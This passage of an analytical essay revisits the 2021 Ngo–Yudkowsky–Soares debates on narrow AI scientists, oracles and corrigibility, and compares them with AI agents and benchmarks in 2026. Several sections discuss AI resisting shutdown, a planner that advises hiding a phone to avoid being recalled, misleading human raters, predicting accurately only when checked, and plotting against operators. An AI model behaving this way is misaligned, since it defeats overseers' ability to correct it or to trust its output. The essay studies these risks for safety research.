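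Ngo thought training could impose the limit automatically. Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky said that after seeing ten, he would not be surprised by a hundred. Ngo said a hundred would surprise him a little, but he assumed it would happen eventually. An agent trained on three-day projects could work for a month if it generalised tenfold, and for most of a year if it generalised a hundredfold.

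### The narrow nanoengineer

On 8 September the two discussed nanosystems, the engineered molecular machines in Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could design them the way a beaver builds good dams, using specialised abilities without being able to learn engineering in general, and whether this limit would make the AI somewhat safe.

Yudkowsky had some doubts based on biology. Iron claws would be useful to many animals, yet no species has evolved to look for iron ore, burn wood into charcoal and smelt the ore in a clay furnace, so specialised abilities do not seem to extend that far. He conceded that such comparisons are unreliable, since AIs play chess and no animal does. Ngo replied that evolution struggles with things that are trivial for human engineers, such as spinning wheels. He suggested that animals might have turned out very differently with a little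 human help, and that people could likewise fill in the gaps for an AI that was not very general.

Yudkowsky answered his own question with "Perhaps, but not by default". He did not know how to do it and thought there were easier ways to get an AGI that could build nanotechnology and also kill everyone. The AI would have to be superhuman at designing nanosystems without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He said that being slightly better than human engineers would not be enough, because then one could gather the smartest people alive to do the work directly.

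Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky said this could be a crux for him. If people could design protein factories that build nanofactories that build nanomachines, without meeting any new kind of difficulty, then perhaps they could just use an AlphaFold 3, and it would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not think they could. (DeepMind released a real AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, and it does not design factories.)

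Yudkowsky explained the difference more fully in a later conversation on scientific reasoning, after Ngo circulated his write-up, using terms he hoped would be useless to AI developers. He said that inventing nanotechnology requires discarding generalisations that governed one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in unfamiliar domains, where simulating a billion training examples is impractical. He said AlphaFold lacked both the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent or use them. He then asked why anything powerful enough to do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself.

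Ngo tried a comparison with cars, which have thousands of parts but need few deep principles to build. Yudkowsky said that steam engines had not worked until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, long before thermodynamics was a science. Tinkering can go further than Yudkowsky allowed when the parts are big enough to handle and failures do little harm. Nanosystems meet neither condition, so Newcomen's engines do not help Ngo's case much.

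Ngo found the general argument fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp jump in ability, but it also made him expect AGI later, leaving more time to do interesting things with narrow AI. He still thought people would find clever ways to combine narrow systems. For example, if there were too few simulations to train on, they could train another narrow system to produce more. Yudkowsky answered that if there are too few real samples to train the system that produces designs, there are also too few to train the system that generates more samples. That is true when every sample has to be measured. For molecules, people can also calculate some samples from quantum mechanics, which takes a lot of computation, and train a network to approximate the calculation. This gets around part of the shortage, but it does not supply the new concepts.

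Yudkowsky took seriously one way the nanoengineer might work. The memorised patterns of current AI might overlap and recombine to produce a system that could design nanosystems but never learned enough to understand the wider world and the humans in it. He called this "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get", meaning plausible compared with other miracles. His model did not predict it, and he did not think that expecting to die justified believing in a particular miracle. He preferred to stay open to any favourable surprise, including ones nobody had thought of.

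Ngo suggested measuring how much extra reward the nanoengineer would get in training from modelling humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. This is a sensible question, and a developer could at least estimate the answer. Yudkowsky rejected the measure, again pointing out that humans build nuclear power plants even though natural selection never rewarded them for it.

### Soares on shallow systems

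In notes he circulated on 12 September, Soares explained why he didn't expect shallow systems to save or destroy the world. A plan that can change the course of history, he argued, has to adapt to circumstances, and its steps have to support one another. He thought that GPT-3 would produce only a vague plan for saving the world, and that a detailed plan forced out of a larger language model would contain impossible actions and steps that undid each other. For example, someone following such a plan might trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which wastes an orange.

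He predicted a phase shift when AIs started making plans without such faults. He expected the real difficulties to come after it, so he put almost none of his effort into aligning shallow systems. He guessed that Ngo took the same argument as a reason to save the world without lasers, and that Ngo saw AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as evidence that this was possible.

If Soares is right, a long record of safe and useful AI is little evidence of what happens afterwards. But he gave no way to measure depth in advance, so anyone who holds his view can say that every AI that has so far done useful work without disaster was shallow.

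### The village idiot

Ngo argued against any sharp boundary below human science. He expected AIs to become better at research than a village idiot before AGI arrived. A village idiot already has the core of general intelligence that, according to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees lack, and Yudkowsky usually regarded the distance from village idiot to Einstein as small. Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI improved from nothing and then stopped within that small gap.

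In his write-up, Ngo had made a similar point by imagining a species with the general intelligence of a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to surviving in a forest. He claimed that such a species would be superhuman at scientific research.

Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence because he suspected that narrow AI, built by gradient descent without much general intelligence, would reach its limits below the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. They then changed the comparison to a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. Ngo thought GPT-3 might already talk more cogently than this person about abstract science. Yudkowsky replied that the person, if paid to practise with an editor for a year, could learn to write better nonsense than GPT-3 about a narrow subject, but that neither would be doing science.

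Yudkowsky thought much the same of a large part of published research. In his view, whole institutions rearrange scientific-sounding sentences without making progress, and the real craft passes from mentor to student in a few lineages. Ngo pointed out that this made it hard to find a test, because a narrow AI could publish well-reviewed papers without proving Yudkowsky wrong. Yudkowsky found a 2015 article about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals with machine-generated text.

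Ngo also wondered whether discovery depends mainly on flashes of insight, produced by pattern-matching that has little to do with pursuing goals. Yudkowsky said this model was false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in the right places, and that even pure intuition about where to look has been shaped by past success and failure.

Ngo and Yudkowsky partly agreed about the effect of narrow tools. Ngo argued that AI's impact would grow smoothly because at every stage humans would do whatever the AI could not. Yudkowsky similarly expected industries that were mostly human plus one thing done by AI, whose owners would collect their profits and attempt nothing more ambitious. But he also guessed that the history of AI would contain some sharp thresholds, as human history does.

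Yudkowsky then imagined a headline saying that GPT-4 had started producing reasonable science papers that were correct. He was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". For a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training, his answer was still largely no. He also considered whether people might manage it within five years by using shallow systems in any way at all, and thought a system able to do this would probably have learned things that added up to depth. He could not rule out a skilful scientist that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he did not expect it.

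### How long a task agents can finish

The five years ended in autumn 2026. By then AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, had become much better at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit, tracks this by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

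*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's task-length estimates, which rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours. METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Its contributors include Beth Barnes, who commented on Ngo's write-up in 2021.

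Estimates of the longer time horizons are rough. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

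Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and the models that followed it was therefore easy, but the progress from half an hour to half a day was not.

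A success rate of 50% is also low for unsupervised work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Ordinary research is harder still. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its internal agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. *GPT-5* had reached 50% on METR's three-hour tasks more than a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from this kind of data that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing. The two measurements differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the benchmark does seem to overstate the agents' abilities.

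These agents are a little like Ngo's scientist with a short memory, since they are often impressive on work that takes a person hours and unreliable on work that takes weeks. The resemblance is imperfect because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an agent may need far less time. More importantly, nobody is trying to preserve the limit. Companies want agents that can finish long projects, so they train for the skill that Ngo hoped training would leave out. METR's original chart, from early 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, and more recent models have doubled it roughly every four. At the faster rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year.

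### Research calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests scientific ability more directly. It uses 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program can check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's ordinary coding tool, solved 49 of the 50 without hints, at an average cost of under three dollars. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong and then found that the expert had made the mistake.

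Contributors often made a problem by altering one they had already published. In one problem, the agent has to redo a paper's black-hole calculation in four dimensions of spacetime instead of five. It has to understand the paper, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. This closely resembles the rough test for shallowness that Ngo and Yudkowsky had agreed on, which was to move slightly outside the training data and watch for failure. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 failed in the way a shallow system would be expected to, by using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly.

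The models still rely heavily on memory. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems, including some that rely on formulas from papers they could not look up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. The researchers ran each agent only once in each setting, and some contributors had used AI on their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain a score of 49 out of 50.

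In the one problem that no agent solved, the agents are given a curve and have to find an equation that would produce it. This is closer to forming a hypothesis than the other problems are, because the solver has to work back from data to a law. But a single question is weak evidence, especially when its solution depends partly on a play on words.

Chandra and colleagues describe all 50 as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Some of the answers would be publishable, but none would be a breakthrough. By October 2026, agents had solved famous problems in mathematics but had produced no notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics. Ngo and Yudkowsky had both guessed that mathematics would be shallower than science, and this order supports them so far.

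In the physicists' experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier but equally good problem when the first is too hard. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which are experiments of a kind. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People still do most of the work of deciding which question to ask, which Yudkowsky listed among the things that nanotechnology would require.

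### Whether the scientists stayed narrow

AI now does a substantial part of some sciences, as Ngo predicted. Human experts choose the problem and the AI carries out the calculation, so his point about people filling the gaps describes current research well. Yudkowsky's doubts about GPT-4 and GPT-5 are harder to assess. He was talking about GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training, whereas the 2026 agents also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. He did not expect a system that had stayed shallow to produce correct science, though he could not rule it out. An agent that adapts unfamiliar calculations in dozens of specialities and corrects the experts is probably not shallow in his sense.

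These systems are not narrow. Astra is a general agent that also writes software, and no single physicist has its breadth. This weakens the proposal Ngo was defending, because its case for safety rested on the AI scientist knowing nothing outside its field. It fits better with his broader view that an AI could become very good at science well before it tried to take over the world. A general agent has done the calculations and handed them over with no sign of the sudden change Soares expected, though neither man claimed the change would come at this level.

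AlphaFold is still the clearest example of an AI that does valuable science and little else. It works because biologists had already chosen the question and collected the training examples. Nobody has done either for nanofactories. A group that wanted a narrow AI to design them would first have to produce that data, and then choose not to give the job to a general agent that already knows the literature and costs a few dollars per problem.

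## Oracles that answer questions or write plans without acting

The proposals for AI scientists and engineers reflected a broader hope that an AI might be quite generally intelligent and still safe if it did only the thinking and people did everything that affects the world. On 5 September Ngo said that alignment research seemed less dangerous to him because it broadly meant "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI leads to outcomes in the world, whatever the programmers write in their code comments.

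The idea came up in four forms during the autumn:

- A question-answerer replies to questions and does nothing else.
- A plan-writer takes a goal and produces instructions for people to carry out.
- A hypothetical planner works out what would achieve a goal in some described situation, which need not be the real one.
- A text predictor guesses how a piece of writing continues. To get work out of it, people give it the opening of a document they would like to read, such as a research paper.

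Writers on AI safety often call such systems oracles. Ngo used the word in a write-up he circulated on 25 September, where he claimed that a human-level oracle would find it hard to apply its intelligence to influencing the world because nobody had trained it for that, much as chimpanzees find it hard to apply theirs to science. Yudkowsky asked in the margin what an oracle AGI was. He wrote that Ngo surely did not just mean an AI that leaves others to carry out its plans, because that AI becomes an agent once somebody adds a switch connecting its output to a motor. On 29 September Ngo removed the word and wrote instead about an AI trained only to answer questions. Yudkowsky said his reply applied equally to that, and asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without needing a dangerously general engine to answer them.

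Ngo did not give an example there of a restricted question whose answer would stop other AI projects, and it is hard to think of one. Questions about whether a theorem is true, or how a protein folds, are restricted enough, but answering them leaves the other projects running. A good answer to "How can we stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI?" would be enough, but it would draw on engineering, politics, psychology and more. Beth Barnes also doubted the comparison with chimpanzees. She thought predicting the world is probably more similar to influencing it than surviving among chimps is to doing science.

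### Consequentialism without an agent

Yudkowsky used "consequentialism" to mean choosing outputs because of what they lead to. MIRI's index to the conversations describes it as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". A system does this if it considers possible outputs, predicts the result of each, scores those results, and produces an output whose result scores well.

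Yudkowsky thought the search could be spread across many places, and could even happen outside a mind. He argued that a person gets food even when moved to a different environment, so something in the person must be finding movements that end in food. In a cat, this search is spread over the whole brain and its history. After a failed hunt, many parts of the brain change slightly, and later the cat just uses the adjusted parts. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex does something impressive without searching for outcomes. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that no animal is made only of visual cortex.

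Ngo suggested on the first day that minds might follow rules as naturally as they pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that reality is complicated, so achieving even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. He said a rulebook that achieved the same results would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo accepted this. Jaan Tallinn commented that people prefer one another to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to trust, and that they are willing to accept some loss of competence in return.

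On 8 September, Ngo imagined a system that is much better than any human at making plans but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to make it safe. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email, since the person only adds a step between the output and its effects.

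Yudkowsky then asked how the system chooses which plans to show people. Ngo anticipated the objection that a system trained on people's approval or rejection of its plans may learn to write plans that win approval instead of good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would still be searching for an outcome, which is people pressing "approve". But he argued that even if the trainers avoided this problem and got exactly the plans they asked for, the plans would still come from a search over outcomes, because following them would lead to outcomes that score well by some measure. He compared asking for a planner that is not consequentialist to asking for "nonwet water", and said that carrying out a plan that had not been selected for its outcome would be like lying on the ground and twitching at random.

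To separate this point from ideas about minds and wishes, he imagined a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but it would be extremely dangerous because some outputs lead to more paperclips by killing the people nearby.

The argument is right about plans that work, but it doesn't show by itself that they are dangerous. Bakers have selected bread recipes for their outcome over centuries, and following one is safe. The danger depends on how powerful the search was, what it was aiming at, and how much of the result a reader can understand. In a later public discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was wrong to hold ideas of this kind to the standard of Newton's theory of gravity, which led to the discovery of Neptune, because they were more like probability theory. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether consequentialism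 was defined well enough to yield predictions at all, and compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity.

### A planner for imagined situations

Ngo next proposed the hypothetical planner. Someone describes a situation that nobody is in, and the system describes how a person in it could reach a given goal. Ngo thought making such plans differed from trying to achieve one's own goals in one's actual situation.

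Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He said that the system was a coherent thing to describe, and that if people could build it, it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had several reservations:

- The planner would have to care only about hypothetical situations, and training it on hypothetical situations might not produce that, just as natural selection did not produce humans who care only about spreading their genes.
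- A text that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to the people reading it in reality.
- Somebody could describe the real world to the planner and ask for a plan.

Yudkowsky considered the last case a useful exercise. He argued that nothing inside the planner changes when someone gives it a real problem, so all the dangerous abilities must already have been there. Soares remarked that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system.

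Moving from the imagined situation to the real one matters most when the description includes the people who will read the plan. A plan can then score better by influencing them, for example by leaving out a fact that would make them stop. If the plan is for a distant imaginary kingdom, hiding facts from its actual readers doesn't improve its score.

In his summary of 10 September, Ngo defined consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve one's goals. By this definition, the hypothetical planner reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist, whereas an AI that chooses its words to get something it wants is one. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on much of this description, but they disagreed about how much safer an AI would be without the second component, and how long it would remain without it.

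### Soares's laser

Soares thought some of this had not come across, and on 12 September he restated the argument in his own words. He argued that saving the world seems to take a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes. If a short series of obvious actions were enough, people could just start. He then asked what a plan must be like to force history into such a narrow range.

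His example was a plan that makes whoever follows it rich and famous by founding a Silicon Valley start-up. Most such plans fail. One that succeeded virtually every time, whoever the competitors were and whatever went wrong, would have to contain very general instructions for noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. Soares concluded that a plan that reliably reaches a distant target is full of mechanisms for correcting its course, regardless of what produced the plan or what the target is. Replacing the fixed plan with a loop in which the AI and its human colleagues keep reviewing the situation does not help, because a loop that reliably reaches the target is also full of such mechanisms.

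Soares compared such a plan to a laser, in which all the photons move in step. To hit a small, faraway target, the beam has to refocus when there is fog and change direction when there are mirrors in the way. In this analogy, shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam with fog, and adjusting its goals is like putting a mirror in its path. The people who do these things want the beam to correct for every interference except theirs, and Soares called such a beam "a very unnatural sort of object".

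He thought someone who really understood minds could build one whose plans always fail to correct in one chosen respect, but he did not expect ordinary training to produce it. MIRI calls the missing property corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off even though they made mistakes when they built it. Yudkowsky called the laser a good analogy and added that he had stronger evidence than a general presumption. A roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days inventing ways to describe an AI that allows its own shutdown, and others in the room had found a flaw in every one.

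### An everyday plan

The same difficulty appears in a much smaller plan. Suppose a family asks a program how to get a grandmother to a wedding in another city by two o'clock, and the program ranks plans by her chance of arriving on time. The simplest plan is to take the morning train, which runs on 90 days out of 100 and is cancelled by fog on the other 10. A better plan corrects for the fog by adding that she should take a coach if there is no train. The coach arrives in time in 80% of those cases, so her chance rises to 90% + 8% = 98%.

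Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the family will ring her on the way and ask her to turn back. If she keeps her phone on and does as they ask, her chance of arriving falls to 0.95 × 98%, or about 93%. Adding the line "leave your phone at home" brings it back to 98%, so the program ranks that plan higher. The program doesn't travel and need not want anything to produce this line, which it found in the same way as it found the coach.

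The family could try to fix the ranking by counting a trip they cancel as a success. But then a plan in which the grandmother makes them cancel, perhaps by saying she feels ill, would rank even higher. They could instead tell the program to assume that nobody will ring. The phone would then no longer affect the ranking, but the program would recommend a non-refundable ticket to save a penny, because it would assume the trip is sure to go ahead.

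Soares described both faults in November, when he explained what had gone wrong with MIRI's own attempts to design a corrigible AI. Some designs gave the AI a reason to persuade people to shut it down, and others led it to bet at absurd odds that nobody would. MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, but Soares wrote that "we failed."

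A real family would notice the line about the phone and cross it out. Most of the case for plan-writers depends on people being able to do the same with much harder plans.

### Ninety-nine per cent on the problem

Ngo thought that training could make a plan-writing AI mostly cooperative. He distinguished the part of a plan that solves the problem from the part that manipulates whoever carries it out. He did not think the two were separable or different in kind, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. For example, trainers could let the AI output only a short, general description of its plan, which would leave little room for manipulation. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good one. He said that the distinction was clear to Ngo but need not be clear inside the AI, where both parts are just outputs that lead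 to results. He also doubted that a short description makes a plan safe, because he thought the danger lay in how hard the AI had to work to find the plan.

Ngo then asked about systems that are better than humans at planning and research, but not unimaginably better. He wondered whether people could train them to spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finishes a thought like "if I did X, that would kill the operators".

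A percentage is a poor measure here. If a system does the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking on a problem and spends 1% of it plotting, that is ten years of plotting. But Ngo's underlying idea, that a mind can have an ability and hardly ever direct it at a particular end, does not depend on the 1%. Many accountants could work out how to rob their employers but go through whole careers without seriously thinking about it. It is much less clear how to train an AI to be like this, or how to check that it is.

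Ngo summarised the reply as a claim that "no training regime" would produce the 99% planner. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant only the training methods that people would come up with first, in the 3 months or 2 years before somebody else destroyed the world. Ngo also argued that the first systems above human level would deviate from pure consequentialism in many ways, as humans do, and that training could influence how. Yudkowsky thought that such deviations already begin to fade at the level of Einstein or John von Neumann. He noted that von Neumann applied his intelligence beyond mathematics and science, since he also had political opinions and helped develop the theory of utility functions. Two or three famous people are weak evidence for a trend, and von Neumann's interest in politics did not make him hard to work with.

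### Reading the plan first

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) covers the subject again, in a discussion from November. Shah had drafted a summary saying Yudkowsky thought that an AI that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky replied that it was not a significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough for humans to save the world with them, and that if they were weaker, the AI was no more useful than a rock. His September concession, which sounds milder, was about a planner that does not optimise the real world at all.

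Shah thought that having humans read an AI's plans would help, even if it didn't solve the problem. He argued that to cause extinction, a plan must be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. A weaker AI couldn't write such a plan, so human review would raise the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible. Shah saw a real chance that this level would be high enough for a pivotal act. Ngo objected to a line in Shah's draft that said people would carry out only the good plans, because he thought plenty of humans would be willing to use AI for things that could destroy the world.

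Shah then asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if they were much more intelligent, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he could, but wouldn't be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger must come from a badly motivated planner. Soares largely agreed. He said the problem would be mostly solved if someone gave him a powerful optimiser that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly, but that aiming the optimiser is the hard part.

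Until then, Shah had misread "the plan itself is dangerous" as a claim that any plan for building nanosystems is dangerous, whoever wrote it. He now understood it to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose a plan that convinces its readers and still serves its own ends. Soares's remark in September that a history-forcing plan is scary regardless of its source had encouraged the first interpretation. The second is easier to defend, but it requires a further argument that AIs will have bad aims before it counts against AIs that only write plans.

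In a later addition to the log, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect an AI to have bad aims. The first is that training selects for aims that happen to match the trainers' intentions in the training situations, and the match may not last when the AI's abilities carry over to new ones. The second applies directly to a planner that people train by rating its plans. People make systematic errors, so an AI that learned perfectly what produces the ratings would learn that misleading people can raise them, which Yudkowsky argued would be fatal.

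Another argument doesn't depend on the oracle having motives. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. If all possible plans were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring a lot of resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. In Wentworth's view, someone who asked for 100 plans and expected half to be reasonable would have to read vastly more to find a good one, and might not recognise it.

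Ngo answered in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument has the same structure for beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, so something must explain why it succeeds for cancer. One commenter tried to defend it even for chess, arguing that an oracle looking for the plan most likely to win might suggest asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, because he had an affair there and would then lose on purpose. Ngo replied that such an oracle might well win more often, but that an AI can play superb chess without considering plans like this, so training for superb chess need not produce an AI that does. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 supports him on a second task, at least to the extent that a general AI found it without seizing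 resources. Neither result is much evidence about tasks that involve other people.

Shah also proposed debate as a way to help the readers. Two copies of an AI answer the same question and then argue, and a human judge rewards the better answer. Training would begin with theorems and factual questions, go on to matters such as the minimum wage, and end with how to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked whether the last answer might be an instruction to email a DNA sequence to a certain address and mix the proteins that come back, and Shah said it could be. Yudkowsky then asked what the judge would do if each AI told the judge that the other's plan was murderous. Shah answered that if the training had generalised perfectly, some large tree of arguments would justify the right plan in terms people could follow. Yudkowsky did not believe the scheme would get that far.

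### Predicting text

A text predictor seems furthest from consequentialism, since its training rewards only correct guesses about the next words. Yudkowsky said on the first day that people sometimes suggested a pivotal act that consisted only of predicting text. He replied that they were trying to get general intelligence by predicting text about deep reasoning, and that this did not help.

Yudkowsky explained why to Shah on 13 November. A system that predicts text about multiplication well enough must contain something that multiplies, and a system that correctly predicts what a scientist will write about a new problem must likewise contain something that does the science. Human scientists do science by pursuing goals: they look for hypotheses that fit the data, notice where these fail, and revise them until the errors go away. Yudkowsky asked whether the predictor would contain a small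 goal-directed mind that works like this or something else that gets the same results. He thought optimists had usually not considered the question.

Shah agreed that the predictor would probably reason in a similar way, and did not think it was safe just because it made predictions. But he argued that humans can pursue a prediction as a step in their work without making it their final goal, and he asked why the predictor's final goal would be a bad one. Yudkowsky described a predictor that pursues 66 separate fragments of the goal of predicting well. As it grows, these might combine into a single goal other than predicting well, and it might then predict accurately only while it expected someone to check. He offered this as a possibility and did not estimate its likelihood.

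At the time, he did not expect text predictors to become that capable. In his scenario, people tinkered with descendants of GPT-4 but never got them to design interesting new things by reasoning in text. A different kind of system, which had also learned from games and robots, ended the world. Shah expected text to be enough eventually, perhaps through training to imitate good human reasoning, and he expected researchers to find a way to let a model think longer about harder problems.

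Shah's guess was closer, since the leading models of 2026 began as text predictors and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Yudkowsky could fairly say that their later reinforcement learning makes them more than predictors. His conditional claim also looks right. A model that solves unpublished physics problems is doing physics, although nobody knows whether it contains anything like the small goal-directed mind he described.

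### Oracles before and after 2021

The debate about oracles was old by 2021. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then all at Oxford, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, which defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They reviewed methods of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky made a similar concession to Ngo.

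Armstrong later worked on what an oracle's answers are selected for. In his design for a counterfactual oracle, the machine sometimes hides an answer from everyone and scores it automatically against what then happens. The oracle earns a reward only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. This works well for forecasts, such as next month's share prices. It does not work for plans, because nobody can carry out a hidden plan, so there is no result to score.

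Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues made the most ambitious recent proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" combines a world model that produces theories to explain data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track uncertainty, so each answer is a probability that takes account of many competing theories. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

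The design addresses several of the objections from 2021. Yudkowsky had asked about the selection criterion, and here training should favour probabilities that follow from the data, whatever readers do with them. An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write, including text meant to deceive. The Scientist AI should instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. It also doesn't need to write plans. In one proposed use, as a guardrail, it estimates the probability that an action suggested by another AI would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the probability is too high. Judging one action at a time doesn't require a search through all possible plans for one that works.

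Yudkowsky's argument about text predictors, made more than three years earlier, still applies to part of this. The proposal describes the calculation that the network should approximate, but he would ask whether the trained network approximates it everywhere or only on the cases tested in training. Bengio and his colleagues hope that because the calculation has a single correct answer, more computing power will bring the network closer to it. That is a better reason for optimism than a language model's training offers, but it does not guarantee good estimates about actions unlike any in the data, which are the actions that matter most for a pivotal act. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which raises the same difficulties as trying to state safety as a theorem, and it protects the world only from AIs whose owners install it.

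AI companies have instead built systems that act. Within about two weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, programmers were connecting it to the internet in a loop so that it carried out its own plans. The best-known attempt, Auto-GPT, often got stuck or repeated the same steps. Yudkowsky was right that the connection takes very little code, but the connected system was not yet good at acting, which fits Ngo's view that acting is a partly separate skill. The companies then trained their models to act, and METR measures the increasingly long tasks that the resulting agents can complete.

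Developers have a commercial reason to build agents instead of oracles, because an oracle has to wait for a person at every step and customers will pay to avoid the wait. Anyone who wants to end the acute risk period with an oracle would therefore have to build it while competitors sell agents, and keep it from being turned into an agent once it became useful.

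## Automating alignment research

Fourteen minutes into his conversation with Yudkowsky on 5 September, Ngo proposed his own candidate task for an AI, which was to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". He had already told Yudkowsky that he was less worried about aligning extremely capable AIs because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. They later talked about theorem-provers, AI scientists and planners, largely as ways of discussing this task.

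Ngo thought alignment research was a comparatively safe task for an AI because it was intellectual work and needed little of the long-term agency required to seize power. He also expected AIs to become good at it first. Since an AI would not share the evolutionary history that made humans seek power, he thought people could fairly safely ask questions of a human-level AI, and even of one noticeably above human level. He wanted to know how far above human level an AI could be before this became unsafe.

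He expected AIs of roughly this kind to create great wealth and useful scientific advances first, in a world that took the prospect of AGI much more seriously. People could also use them to produce a lot of training data for rewarding AIs that follow instructions. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be much time for this. He guessed that the world would have roughly human-level AGI for less than five years before someone could destroy the world by making the same AI more powerful, though he held this view less firmly than some of his others.

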